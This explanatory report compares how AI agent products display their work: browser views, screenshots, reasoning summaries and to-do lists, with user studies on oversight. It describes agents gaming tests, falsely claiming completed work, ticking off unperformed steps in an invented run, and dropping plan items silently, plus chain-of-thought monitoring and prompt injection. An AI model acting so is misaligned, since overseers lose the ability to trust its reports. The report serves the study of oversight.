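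Slower answers did not receive more favourable votes, which fits Buell and Norton's finding that the display, not the waiting, raised ratings. But in a smaller laboratory study by Tan and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues summarise, people who waited 2 seconds for a chatbot to begin its answer rated it as less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds.

Neither AI study involved an activity panel. Visitors to compar:IA watched the answer itself appear, and Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters gave credit for effort or found text easier to follow when it appeared gradually. The effect on research agents therefore remains a plausible guess. The panel may also have other effects. ChatGPT's users can interrupt a run that is heading in the wrong direction, which people watching the animation of airline searches could not do.

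However, a panel designed for checking would mark failed searches and pages the agent never opened, while one designed for reassurance would emphasize the number of websites visited. According to the write-up of the Gemini talk, Gemini's count of websites created an unintended incentive, presumably because a larger number looks like better research. But when Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

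## Live screens, narration and screenshots in operator-style agents

A user can check a research report against the pages it cites, but an operator-style agent often leaves its result in someone else's system, such as a restaurant's booking list or a shop's order records. Products show the agent's work through a live view of the browser, a line of narration for each step, stored screenshots or, less often, a replay.

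### From screenshot to click

Operator-style agents run in the same loop as other agents, but their tool calls are usually mouse and keyboard actions and the results are screenshots. OpenAI's developer guide to computer use gives the example of a web page with a search box. The model may first request a screenshot. It then returns a list of actions, such as a left click 405 pixels across and 157 down, followed by typing "penguin". The developer's software carries these out and sends back a new screenshot.

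Each action the model requests, such as a click, has a status. "Completed" means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the software still has to carry it out. If a product showed that status as a tick beside the step, the user might see a tick for a click that hadn't happened.

Some agents also read the page's structure, the browser's internal description of its text, buttons and fields. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, can read this structure as well as error messages and network requests, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. An agent that reads the structure can respond to text that a person looking at the same page can't see.

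OpenAI recommends a different method for GPT-6 Astra, where the model writes a short program to operate the browser. One program can contain several clicks, a loop and conditions. OpenAI advises developers to return a screenshot after a short group of actions, so a page that appears and disappears between screenshots may not be captured. The code is an exact record of the commands, but most people using an agent to book a hotel probably couldn't read it.

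### Magentic-UI, step by step

Magentic-UI, an open research interface from Microsoft, puts most of these displays in one window. Its agent can use a browser, run code and handle files inside a sealed-off environment. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe the interface in detail. One of their test tasks, adding a Hawaiian pizza from a restaurant called TangleTown to an online cart, shows how its parts work together.

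The user types the request and receives a proposed plan, which they can edit before the agent starts. The plan for the pizza might have one step for finding the restaurant's ordering page and another for adding the item. As the agent works, the text panel lists each action on its own line under its plan step. Collapsing a step replaces its action lines with a summary. When the run ends, a "Final Answer" appears in the same panel with a summary of the process.

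A second panel shows the browser live, and the user can take over at any point. Magentic-UI also saves screenshots at regular intervals. If an action has a matching screenshot, its line has an icon that opens the image, so the user can compare the model's description of the step with what the website displayed. The user can switch between several tasks and send messages in a chat box, and must approve any action the agent can't undo.

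In the first of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' user studies, one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser panel showed that the cart held only two. The text in the log was quicker to read than the browser panel.

### Products that closed, moved or changed names

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent and closed the Operator website. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available. The notice directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a "cloud browser" running on a separate computer. OpenAI also scheduled Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, to stop working on 9 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, the company was moving Atlas's functions into ChatGPT and Codex,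 including a new desktop app and a Chrome extension.

The Claude in Chrome side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks. On Enterprise plans, an administrator has to enable this first. Cowork also has its own browser inside the Claude desktop app.

Google's "auto browse" operates the user's own Chrome browser. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks, can use auto browse or a remote browser. Gemini Agent, a separate product, was available to subscribers to Google's Ultra plan in the United States in March 2026. Manus and Perplexity's Comet were on the market at the end of 2025, when Staufer and colleagues classed Manus as a chat application with agent tools and Comet as a browser agent.

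### What appears during the run

The table follows the companies' help pages, apart from the narration in auto browse, which comes from press coverage.

| Product | During the run | Afterwards | How passwords stay out of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Progress in the conversation; a link to the live browser for takeover | The conversation and any screenshots in it | A secure form sends them directly to the remote browser |
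| Claude in Chrome | The page itself, in a coloured group of tabs, beside a side panel | The session in the user's history | The password manager 1Password can fill them in |
| Auto browse in Chrome | The page itself, in a marked tab, with narration in a side panel | The chat, and visited sites marked in Chrome's history | Google Password Manager can fill them in |
| Gemini Agent (March 2026) | A remote browser that the user can open from the chat | The chat; a shared copy includes browser screenshots | The user takes control and types them into the page |

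Agents that use a browser on the user's own computer are the easiest to watch. When Google launched auto browse in January, 9to5Google (2026) described a tab with a glow around it and a side panel that narrated each step. The user can read other sites while the agent works and switch back to its tab. In Cowork, the built-in browser opens beside the task, and links in the transcript open in the same panel, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a mode in which the user can also select part of a page and attach a comment for ChatGPT to act on.

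A remote browser can keep working after the user has shut the computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to follow progress in the conversation, so they mostly see text. To see the browser itself, they can ask to take it over and open the link ChatGPT provides. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that this didn't always work in August 2026. Sometimes ChatGPT asked the reviewer to take over, but the screen had frozen or the login panel never appeared. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on the reviewer's Mac, and worked better on an iPhone.

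Gemini Spark can switch between the two kinds of browser during a task. If the user's computer turns off, Spark may carry on in a remote browser, so the tab the user was watching no longer shows the work. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, pressing Stop in the Chrome side panel ends the browsing there, but Gemini may continue the task in the remote browser or with another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different Stop button, in Spark's text box. A user who sees the agent doing something wrong could easily press the first button and assume that the whole task has stopped.

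### Confirmations, takeover and watch mode

These products require the user's attention mainly for confirmations, when the agent pauses to ask whether it may go ahead, and takeovers, when the user operates the browser for a while and then hands it back. OpenAI's earlier agents also had a watch mode, which required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in Atlas paused on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user was watching.

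OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode, which would be hard to combine with a browser that keeps working after the user turns off their phone. Instead, ChatGPT asks by default before it opens a new website, and separately before it does anything costly or hard to reverse, such as confirming a booking. Users can let ChatGPT vet websites itself, but it still asks before those costly or hard-to-reverse actions.

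Watch mode could show the user how the agent reached the final button, whereas a confirmation describes only the action the agent is about to take. The launch version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* listed what users should check at that point, including the website, recipient, item, date and price. In the Lisbon example, a confirmation that copied the dates from the booking page would expose the error. If the model instead took the dates from the user's request, the confirmation would show 14 to 17 May and the user would approve the wrong booking.

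Google's auto browse shows a plan before it starts and asks for confirmation before actions such as sending messages, submitting forms or changing the user's data. It may hand some final steps over to the user, including payments, accepting terms of service and creating accounts. 9to5Google reports that users must press the "buy" button themselves, which means they at least see the shop's own checkout page.

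Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, in which Claude asks before each action, works under an automatic safety check, or works with neither. The Cowork side panel starts in the automatic mode, so Claude doesn't ask before every action by default. The older panel's manual mode showed a plan for the user to approve, but the Cowork panel doesn't. According to the guide, Claude needs the user's permission in every mode to delete anything permanently or enter potentially sensitive information.

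The automatic check looks for dangers such as an attempt to send private data elsewhere. Before consequential actions, such as submitting a form, it also compares the action with the user's request, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. This comparison could catch a booking for the wrong nights. But if the user asked only for a recommendation, as in the Lisbon example, the agent might never take an action that triggers it.

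Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent about purchases. The permissions guide lists them among the actions Claude may not take in any mode, but according to the announcement of the new side panel, Claude asks the user before buying something. Until Anthropic resolves the inconsistency, users can't assume the extension will refuse to spend money.

### Screenshots and passwords after the run

ChatGPT agent, which no longer exists, had the clearest retention period. OpenAI kept its screenshots and browsing history with the conversation until the user deleted the conversation, then removed them from its systems within 90 days. For the cloud browser, OpenAI doesn't specify a number of days and refers users to their general data settings.

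Claude in Chrome can take screenshots of anything visible in a tab where it is working, and these become part of the conversation. The automatic safety check can also see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains both practices but gives no retention period for either. It warns users not to open the side panel on pages with information they don't want stored.

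Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, but users can choose a shorter or longer period, according to *Gemini*, a page on Google's safety website. The page doesn't mention screenshots. The information Google collects includes the steps its technologies take to do a task, according to its privacy notice of 26 October 2026 (Google, 2026), but users can't necessarily see those steps. For auto browse, Google's help page points users to the chat and to Chrome's history, where a small icon marks the sites that Gemini visited. When a Spark task uses both the browser on the user's computer and the remote browser, some of the browsing data is stored in each place.

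Companies deliberately leave some things out of the record, mainly passwords. When a user took over ChatGPT agent's browser, OpenAI stopped capturing screenshots until the user handed it back. This protected whatever the user typed, but it also left the user's actions out of the record. If the user changed a delivery address during the takeover, the screenshots would show at most the new address, and someone looking at them later might think the agent had changed it.

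In the cloud browser, login details entered in the secure form go straight to the remote browser, so the model doesn't see them and ChatGPT doesn't store them. A second model first checks the request for signs of phishing. OpenAI's help page doesn't include the older promise that screenshots stop during a takeover, so anything users type outside the form may not be equally private. Users stay signed in for later tasks until the session expires or they clear the browser's data.

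Anthropic and Google rely on password managers for logins. 1Password can fill in a login for Claude after the user approves the request with a fingerprint or face scan, and the password never enters the conversation. Google Password Manager works similarly for auto browse. If Spark needs other sensitive details, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* tells users to take control of the browser and type the details into the web page, because anything they type in the task thread becomes part of it.

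Even without such exclusions, the stored record may be incomplete. Codex can operate a user's signed-in Chrome browser through an extension, and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* says the company keeps no separate, complete record of what Codex does there. It stores only what enters the conversation, such as page text that Codex read, screenshots, tool calls and summaries. If Codex clicks a button and doesn't read the next page, the record may contain the request to click but nothing about what the click did.

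A replay would let a user watch the run again from the beginning. Claude Code can save a sequence of browser actions as an animated image, but in Anthropic's example, the user asks for the recording as part of the task. The feature is meant for demonstrations, and a user who becomes suspicious afterwards can't make a recording of the earlier run. Gemini Agent's shared chats came closer to a replay, since they included screenshots of what the agent did in its remote browser. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns users to check them for private information before sharing the public link.

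### Why this work is the hardest to check

When an operator-style agent sends a message or cancels a reservation, no diff shows the change, and the user may be unable to undo it. The same problem arises on the user's own computer. OpenAI's *Computer Use* warns that when Codex operates Mac programs, its changes may not appear in the Codex review pane until the program saves them to disk and the project tracks the file. A change to an app's settings may never appear there.

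Websites also change after the agent visits them. Suppose the user in Lisbon opens the hotel's page an hour later and sees €340 instead of €288. The agent may have misread the price, searched for different nights or found a room that has since sold out. A screenshot from the time of the search could settle this if it shows both the price and the dates.

A screenshot normally shows only the part of a page that was on the screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to use Magentic-UI to find all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, the agent saw the heading of the appetiser section but never scrolled down to the recipes under it. The screenshot would be accurate, but to catch the mistake a user would have to notice the heading and wonder what was below it. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page to redirect the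 agent. The text may be invisible to a person looking at the same page, so the user would see the agent do something odd without seeing why.

Narration has a different weakness, because a line such as "Adding the pizza to the cart" can describe either what the model is trying to do or what it has done. The line looks the same if the click misses the button or the shop rejects the item. Google warns that auto browse may add the wrong quantity to a cart, buy something without permission or report that a task is finished when it isn't. A successful task can also look like a failure, because OpenAI listed a known fault at the cloud browser's launch that could leave the final screenshot blank. A user who then tried again might send a business the same enquiry twice.

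OpenAI tells developers to check the outcome of a run instead of relying on the model's final answer. A user can do this by opening the cart, the order history or the restaurant's confirmation email, which takes less time than reading the trace and is better evidence. But this doesn't show what else the agent did. Chrome's auto browse chooses which sites to use and may give them the user's personal information. Chrome's history shows which sites the agent visited, but not what it typed there.

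## Reasoning summaries in place of the model's reasoning

Most agents now run on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. Few products show users this text in full, and the rest show a reasoning summary or nothing.

### From working text to summary

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a reasoning model restates the task in its own words, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that don't work. In an agent, the model can reason again after every tool result. OpenAI says this reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

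Anthropic uses a separate model to summarize the reasoning. The model doing the work never receives the summary, so it can't correct mistakes there. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a user asks for the capital of France and the model replies in one sentence. The summary of its reasoning, headed "Answering a simple question", is four sentences long, and one of them is about possibly adding a hint of the city's charm. The user therefore reads about an idea that the model left out of its reply.

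Codex run records contain an encrypted block because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call. Anthropic sends developers a similar block, and the developer's software returns either kind unread with the next request. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* (June 2026), McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code saves on disk and finding a 600-character encrypted string instead of text. Customers pay for the full length of the hidden text, so developers can use the token count on the bill to estimate roughly how much a summary leaves out.

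Some recent Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching the agent. In Anthropic's example, the model reports that a login fails because the program never renews an expired token, and it names the file it is about to edit. The working model writes these updates itself, but the user still receives a shortened version. The model can skip them and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls, where the user has the most to follow.

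### Four companies compared

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to run, shows the full reasoning text of its R1 model.

| Company | In its products | Through its developer interface |
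|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summaries in Codex and deep research | A summary if the developer requests one, plus an encrypted copy of the reasoning |
| Anthropic | Hidden by default in Claude Code; a setting brings back summaries | A summary, off by default on newer models, plus an encrypted copy |
| Google | Summaries in Gemini | Summaries in AI Studio, plus encrypted "thought signatures" |
| DeepSeek (R1) | The full text | The full text |

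Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page for Amazon's cloud customers. With all Claude 5 models, developers receive no readable reasoning unless they ask for it, and no setting returns the full reasoning.

Google's practice is less clear. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that summaries had replaced the raw reasoning in AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini. But *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares companies' documentation as of May 2026, lists another Google console as showing raw reasoning. It also lists a full-text option for Anthropic that Anthropic's guide says is unavailable, so the Google entry may be wrong too.

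A model may not return a reasoning summary even when one is requested. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a reply on the company's behalf described missing summaries as expected behaviour for the older o3 model, particularly when a request included tools. This is relevant to agents because they nearly always use tools.

### Why companies hide the text

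One reason companies show summaries instead of the model's reasoning is to stop competitors from copying the model through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output. OpenAI discards the encrypted reasoning if a conversation moves to another organisation, another model family or a less capable model, and calls this one of its "safeguards against distillation". Anthropic refers more vaguely to "preventing misuse". Several of its models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

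A second reason is safety monitoring. If a company trained a model to keep its reasoning presentable, the model might learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour while still misbehaving. In March 2025, OpenAI therefore argued for leaving the reasoning unrestricted. It acknowledged that the unfiltered text might break its content policies and be unfit for users, and suggested that a separate model could summarise or clean it. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper on the subject, describes an agent that was supposed to repair a small code project and whose reasoning showed that it was gaming the tests.

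This argument depends on companies keeping the reasoning out of the scoring during training. Hiding the reasoning from users doesn't ensure this, and companies have sometimes failed to do it. OpenAI accidentally let a grader score reasoning text in 1.5% of the practice runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by the AI safety group Redwood Research. The group's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes repeated accidents of this kind at Anthropic.

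Companies also hide reasoning because it adds clutter and delay. When Cherny defended Claude Code's new default in April 2026, he said that skipping the summaries made responses faster and that few people read them. Interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) give some support to the point about clutter. People who tried to find errors in reasoning text described it as too long, repetitive and hard to follow, especially where the model corrected itself. Some stopped tracing the argument and searched the web to check a step.

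The arguments about monitoring and content justify replacing the model's original reasoning with a summary. Only the arguments about clutter and delay support showing nothing, and a setting that lets users turn summaries on or off would address both problems.

### What users objected to

Olson's *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026), a Bloomberg column of 27 May, brought the change to the general press. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises the column, some developers at workshops in London pointed out that recent versions of Claude Code no longer displayed running text about the model's reasoning. They also felt pushed out of programming as the tool produced code for hours or days. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, called the system "incredibly secure"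 and said the problem was too little communication, not a lack of controls.

Wu's point about communication was reasonable, since Cherny had already explained how to turn the summaries back on. But a system's security is a separate matter from whether developers can tell what it is working on, and no setting could give them the original text of the model's reasoning.

Developers who replied to Cherny described how they used the reasoning. One stopped Claude when it was heading in the wrong direction and, after a failure, read back to see what had gone wrong before trying again. Another often realised while reading that they had left an instruction out of the prompt. A third associated the word "pragmatic" with poor fixes, and ran a program that watched the reasoning of unattended agents for the word and interrupted them when it appeared.

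Others in the discussion doubted that the text was a reliable guide. One had often seen Claude write confused, irrelevant reasoning and then take the correct action. Another argued that reviewing the code was a better way to find out what the agent had done. That is good advice, but a review happens after the code is written, so it can't save the time spent writing the wrong code.

### How much the summary leaves out

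Companies hide the original reasoning, so outsiders can rarely compare it with the summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports one such comparison for Claude models on competition mathematics problems, where the hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary. One summary left out all the mathematics and covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting the answer. A user couldn't have known that the main part was missing.

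Asking the model to explain itself in its answer doesn't recover its hidden reasoning. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared hidden reasoning with reasoning written in the answer in six models. The two differed in features such as how much the model checked its work and backtracked. For some models, one or two such features could distinguish hidden reasoning from reasoning in the answer with more than 90% accuracy. The difference was larger on harder problems.

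### Whether the reasoning determined the action

Even the full text of the reasoning may leave out what led the model to its answer. One reply to Cherny quoted a 2025 Anthropic study in which researchers gave models hints, confirmed that the models had used them, and counted how often the written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, an accurate summary of the reasoning would have omitted the hint too.

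Written steps may also have little effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on classifying 100 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Only about 14% of the model's reasoning steps were necessary to the answer. When prompted to explain why each step was needed, the model wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the share of necessary steps rose by only about one percentage point. However, the task is easy, and a capable model could probably classify most of the sentences without writing anything first.

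A model's written reasoning is more informative on harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR suggests treating the text as a scratchpad for difficult work rather than as the model's account of how it thought. On this view, the text should be more informative about a long debugging job than about a one-line change.

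This advantage may shrink as models become able to do more work without written reasoning. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

Readers also misjudge which steps mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones and asked people to identify the influential ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most participants agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. So a user who reads the original reasoning may see a chain of causes that isn't there.

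### Experiments with readers

A display could still help people spot wrong answers, even if it misrepresents how the model reached them. Palod and colleagues tested this on difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

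| What the group saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

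Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people without informing them. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, but no more wrong ones. People who saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, did accept more wrong answers. The summary group's small advantage over the answer-only group may be due to chance, since each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The result is still discouraging, because people who saw the summary accepted about half of the wrong answers.

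Participants judged answers less accurately when they rated the full reasoning as helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they rated the reasoning as unhelpful. They seem to have used the reasoning mainly to decide whether the model sounded competent.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment that inserted errors into reasoning text. Participants who noticed an error trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the flawed reasoning almost as much as other participants trusted reasoning without errors.

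The layout of the text also matters, and people don't necessarily prefer the one that works best. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people short solutions, some with a single inserted mistake, in six formats. Participants picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step text, but only 57.1% of the time with a format that set out a plan and then carried it out. They raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct solutions with the step-by-step text and 19.2% with the planned format. More people named the planned format as their favourite (26%) than the step-by-step text (22%).

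These solutions averaged about four steps, far fewer than in an agent's reasoning on a long job. The comparison is also uneven because, for one of the three problem sets, Lim and colleagues could insert mistakes in only two of the formats. Still, a company that chooses a format by asking users which they like could easily pick one that makes errors harder to find.

None of these experiments used the summaries that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google show their customers. Palod and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, write their summaries.

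### Catching a misread request

A summary is most useful for checking whether the agent has understood the request. The user may not be able to judge a proof or a database change, but they know what they asked for. If the summary describes a different task, they can stop the agent and clarify. If the summary was inaccurate, stopping the agent loses them only a little time.

Complaints on Google's forum were largely about this use. One user had relied on Gemini's raw reasoning to spot and correct the model's misinterpretations, and with only summaries had to guess whether it had understood. The user had also found that the raw reasoning described flaws in their own material that were missing from the final answer.

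For this purpose, the text has to appear early, while the user is watching, and contain details that the user can compare with the request. The summary in the Lisbon example, "Looking for refundable rooms on the requested dates", fails because it doesn't give the dates. "Looking for refundable rooms from 15 to 18 May" would let the user stop the agent before it opened any hotel listings.

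## Displayed plans and to-do lists compared with actions taken

A to-do list shows the steps an agent intends to take, which gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding early. The agent marks each step as pending, in progress or done. In several products the model itself ticks off the steps, so a tick means only that the model considers the step done. As the ticks build up, users can easily start to mistake the list for a record of finished work.

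### Where the ticks come from

In Claude Code, the model creates and updates the to-do list through tool calls. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude adds an item as pending, sets it to in progress when it starts the work, and marks it completed "when the task finishes successfully". The model decides whether the task has succeeded, and it can delete items it no longer needs. If it marks "Run the tests" completed, the run record contains the call that changed the item's status, but it contains a separate entry for the test command only if the model ran it.

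Codex has a similar tool called `update_plan`. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build their own displays for Codex, describes plan updates and commands as separate events. A command's event can include its output, duration and exit code, a number that normally shows whether the command ended in an error. A plan step has only its wording and status, so a reader has to work out which command completed it.

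Cursor introduced to-do lists to make long tasks "easier to understand and track". Its agent breaks a task into steps and can update the list as it works. The list appears in the chat, and also in Slack for teams that connect it. In Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent first studies the project and asks questions, and the user edits the plan before clicking to build.

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* mentions "progress indicators" that show what Claude is doing at each step, but does not explain how the product generates them. Camp Claude, a training course, describes a numbered list with checkmarks on finished steps and a highlight on the current one. Cowork shares Claude Code's underlying design, so its checkmarks probably come from the model too.

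ChatGPT's deep research shows the plan and the activity history separately, so the user has to compare them to find out whether the agent followed the plan. For instance, if the plan included comparing running costs, the history should contain searches about cost.

Replit, whose agent builds apps, comes closest to tying "done" to a recorded event. *How the task board works* describes a board with columns for drafts, active tasks, tasks ready for review and tasks that are done. A task counts as done after the user reviews its work log, test results and preview, then applies its changes to the main version of the app. But according to Replit, the Done column also holds tasks that the user archived before work began or cancelled after building had started, so a task can appear there even if the agent didn't build it. The status applies to a whole task, not to the steps within it.

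Two of the largest products no longer show a list by default. Claude Code provides its to-do tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer models keep track of their work without a written list. Codex made its planning tool optional in version 0.152.0, released on 1 September 2026 (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.152.0*). Vaughan warns that the model may stop updating its plan without any error message. The plan that the user approved before the run then stays the same, and someone who doesn't know the tool is now optional might think the agent had done nothing.

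### Cursor's stuck to-do lists

Cursor users have reported to-do lists that stopped matching the agent's work. In the forum thread *Cursor keeps ignoring its own To-Do list*, one user described a list that had grown to more than 60 items because the agent never updated or cleared it. Someone replied that this was a known issue with Plan Mode. Another user reported the same problem outside Plan Mode, with lists shared between chats and items left open after the agent had done them.

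In a second thread, *Cursor does not use a to-do list*, the agent created new, empty items instead of using the existing ones. The reply described a broader fault in which lists might not update, might not correctly mark tasks as complete or might contain blank text.

In most of these reports, the agent finished the work but didn't tick it off the list. A user who checks the files will find the work done, so the main harm is confusion and perhaps some repeated effort. *Plan mode does not finalize the to-do list* describes a more worrying case. After Cursor had built a simple web page, the user asked whether the plan was finished and, if so, told the agent to complete the list. The agent said it had, but the list on the screen didn't change. The user could easily catch this false claim because the list was visible, but a false claim about a database or a sent message would be much harder to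 notice.

### Four kinds of mismatch in one run

In this invented run, a user asks a coding agent to add a date filter to a shop's order page. The agent lists six items, removes one partway through and ticks off the other five. Its log contains eight actions, not counting updates to the list.

| Item | Final status | Actions in the log | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the current filter code | Ticked | Opened two files | Yes |
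| Add the date filter | Ticked | Edited two files | Yes |
| Add a test for orders with no date | Removed | None | No |
| Run the full test suite | Ticked | Ran one test file, which passed | No |
| Try the filter in a browser | Ticked | None | No |
| Update the user guide | Ticked | Edited the guide | Yes |
| (No item) | Never listed | Installed a date library; changed a database setting | Not applicable |

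The agent ticked off the browser check without doing it, which a reader could discover by searching the log for browser actions. It also replaced the test suite step with an easier one, which is harder to detect. The log shows a passing test run, so a reader has to notice that the command named only one file.

The agent also installed a library and changed the database settings, neither of which was on its to-do list. Installing a library may be a reasonable part of adding a filter, but the user might have objected to the database change and would not have learned of it from the list alone.

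The removed item is an example of an agent revising its plan without telling the user. The user never had the chance to decide whether to drop the test, and the final list looks complete. Agents often have good reasons to change a plan, and the missing test would have been pointless if every order in this shop has a date.

Some displays make such changes especially easy to miss. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a shared standard for connecting coding agents to editors, each update contains the whole plan, and the editor must replace the old version completely. A dropped item disappears from view unless the editor keeps earlier versions. Codex lets the model explain a change to its plan but doesn't require it to. In Claude Code, deleting an item is itself a tool call, so the run record shows the deletion even if the display doesn't.

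### Measuring the mismatch

Two simple fractions describe how well a list matches a log:

- Share of items carried out = items whose required actions all appear in the log ÷ all items on the list
- Share of actions covered = logged actions that belong to an item ÷ all logged actions

The agent carried out three of the six items in its original plan, or 50%. The final list has five items, all ticked in the display. The share rises to 60% when measured against that list, although the agent did no more work. Anyone comparing products would therefore need to use the original plan or report both figures.

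Six of the eight actions belong to an item, so the share of actions covered is 75%. The six include running the single test file, which the agent did for the test-suite item even though it didn't complete that item.

A program can start matching to-do items with actions by using the times at which each item changed status. Any action taken between an item's "in progress" and "completed" marks probably belongs to that item. An item with no actions between those marks is worth checking, though some steps, such as choosing between two designs, don't need a tool call. The method fails if the model ticks off several items together at the end.

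In Claude Code, the tool call that creates a to-do item doesn't contain the item's identifier, which arrives later with the tool's result. Anthropic points out that a program that logs only the calls can't match later updates to an item, such as ticking it off, with the item they change.

A person or another model has to compare the wording of each plan or to-do item with what the agent did. "Run the full test suite" is fairly easy to judge, but two reviewers could disagree about "Improve the error messages".

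Neither fraction measures whether the result is right. In the Lisbon example, an item called "Set the dates" would count as carried out even though the agent set the wrong dates. A low share of actions covered isn't necessarily a problem, because agents open many files that nobody would bother to list. The unlisted actions that matter most are those that change something.

The same comparison can be made for completion reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure how much of the log a report mentions, which is close to the second fraction but uses claims instead of plan items. The false reports they found are equivalent to false ticks, but a handful of examples is too few to estimate a rate.

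### Whether people can judge a plan

A list could still protect users if they could recognise a bad plan before the agent acts on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, then carried it out in a simulated environment, turning each main step into one action.

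Participants were in four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the plan, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Half the plans had a flaw. All participants said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the execution to produce a correct outcome.

The table compares the group that had no control over the agent with the group that could both edit the plan and correct the actions. The trust figures for the flawed plans are 100% minus the share who distrusted them.

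| Task | Agent's plan | Trusted the plan (no control) | Correct result (no control) | Correct result (full control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 90% |
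| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People with no control could hardly tell the flawed plans from the correct ones, trusting the flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the correct ones 87%.

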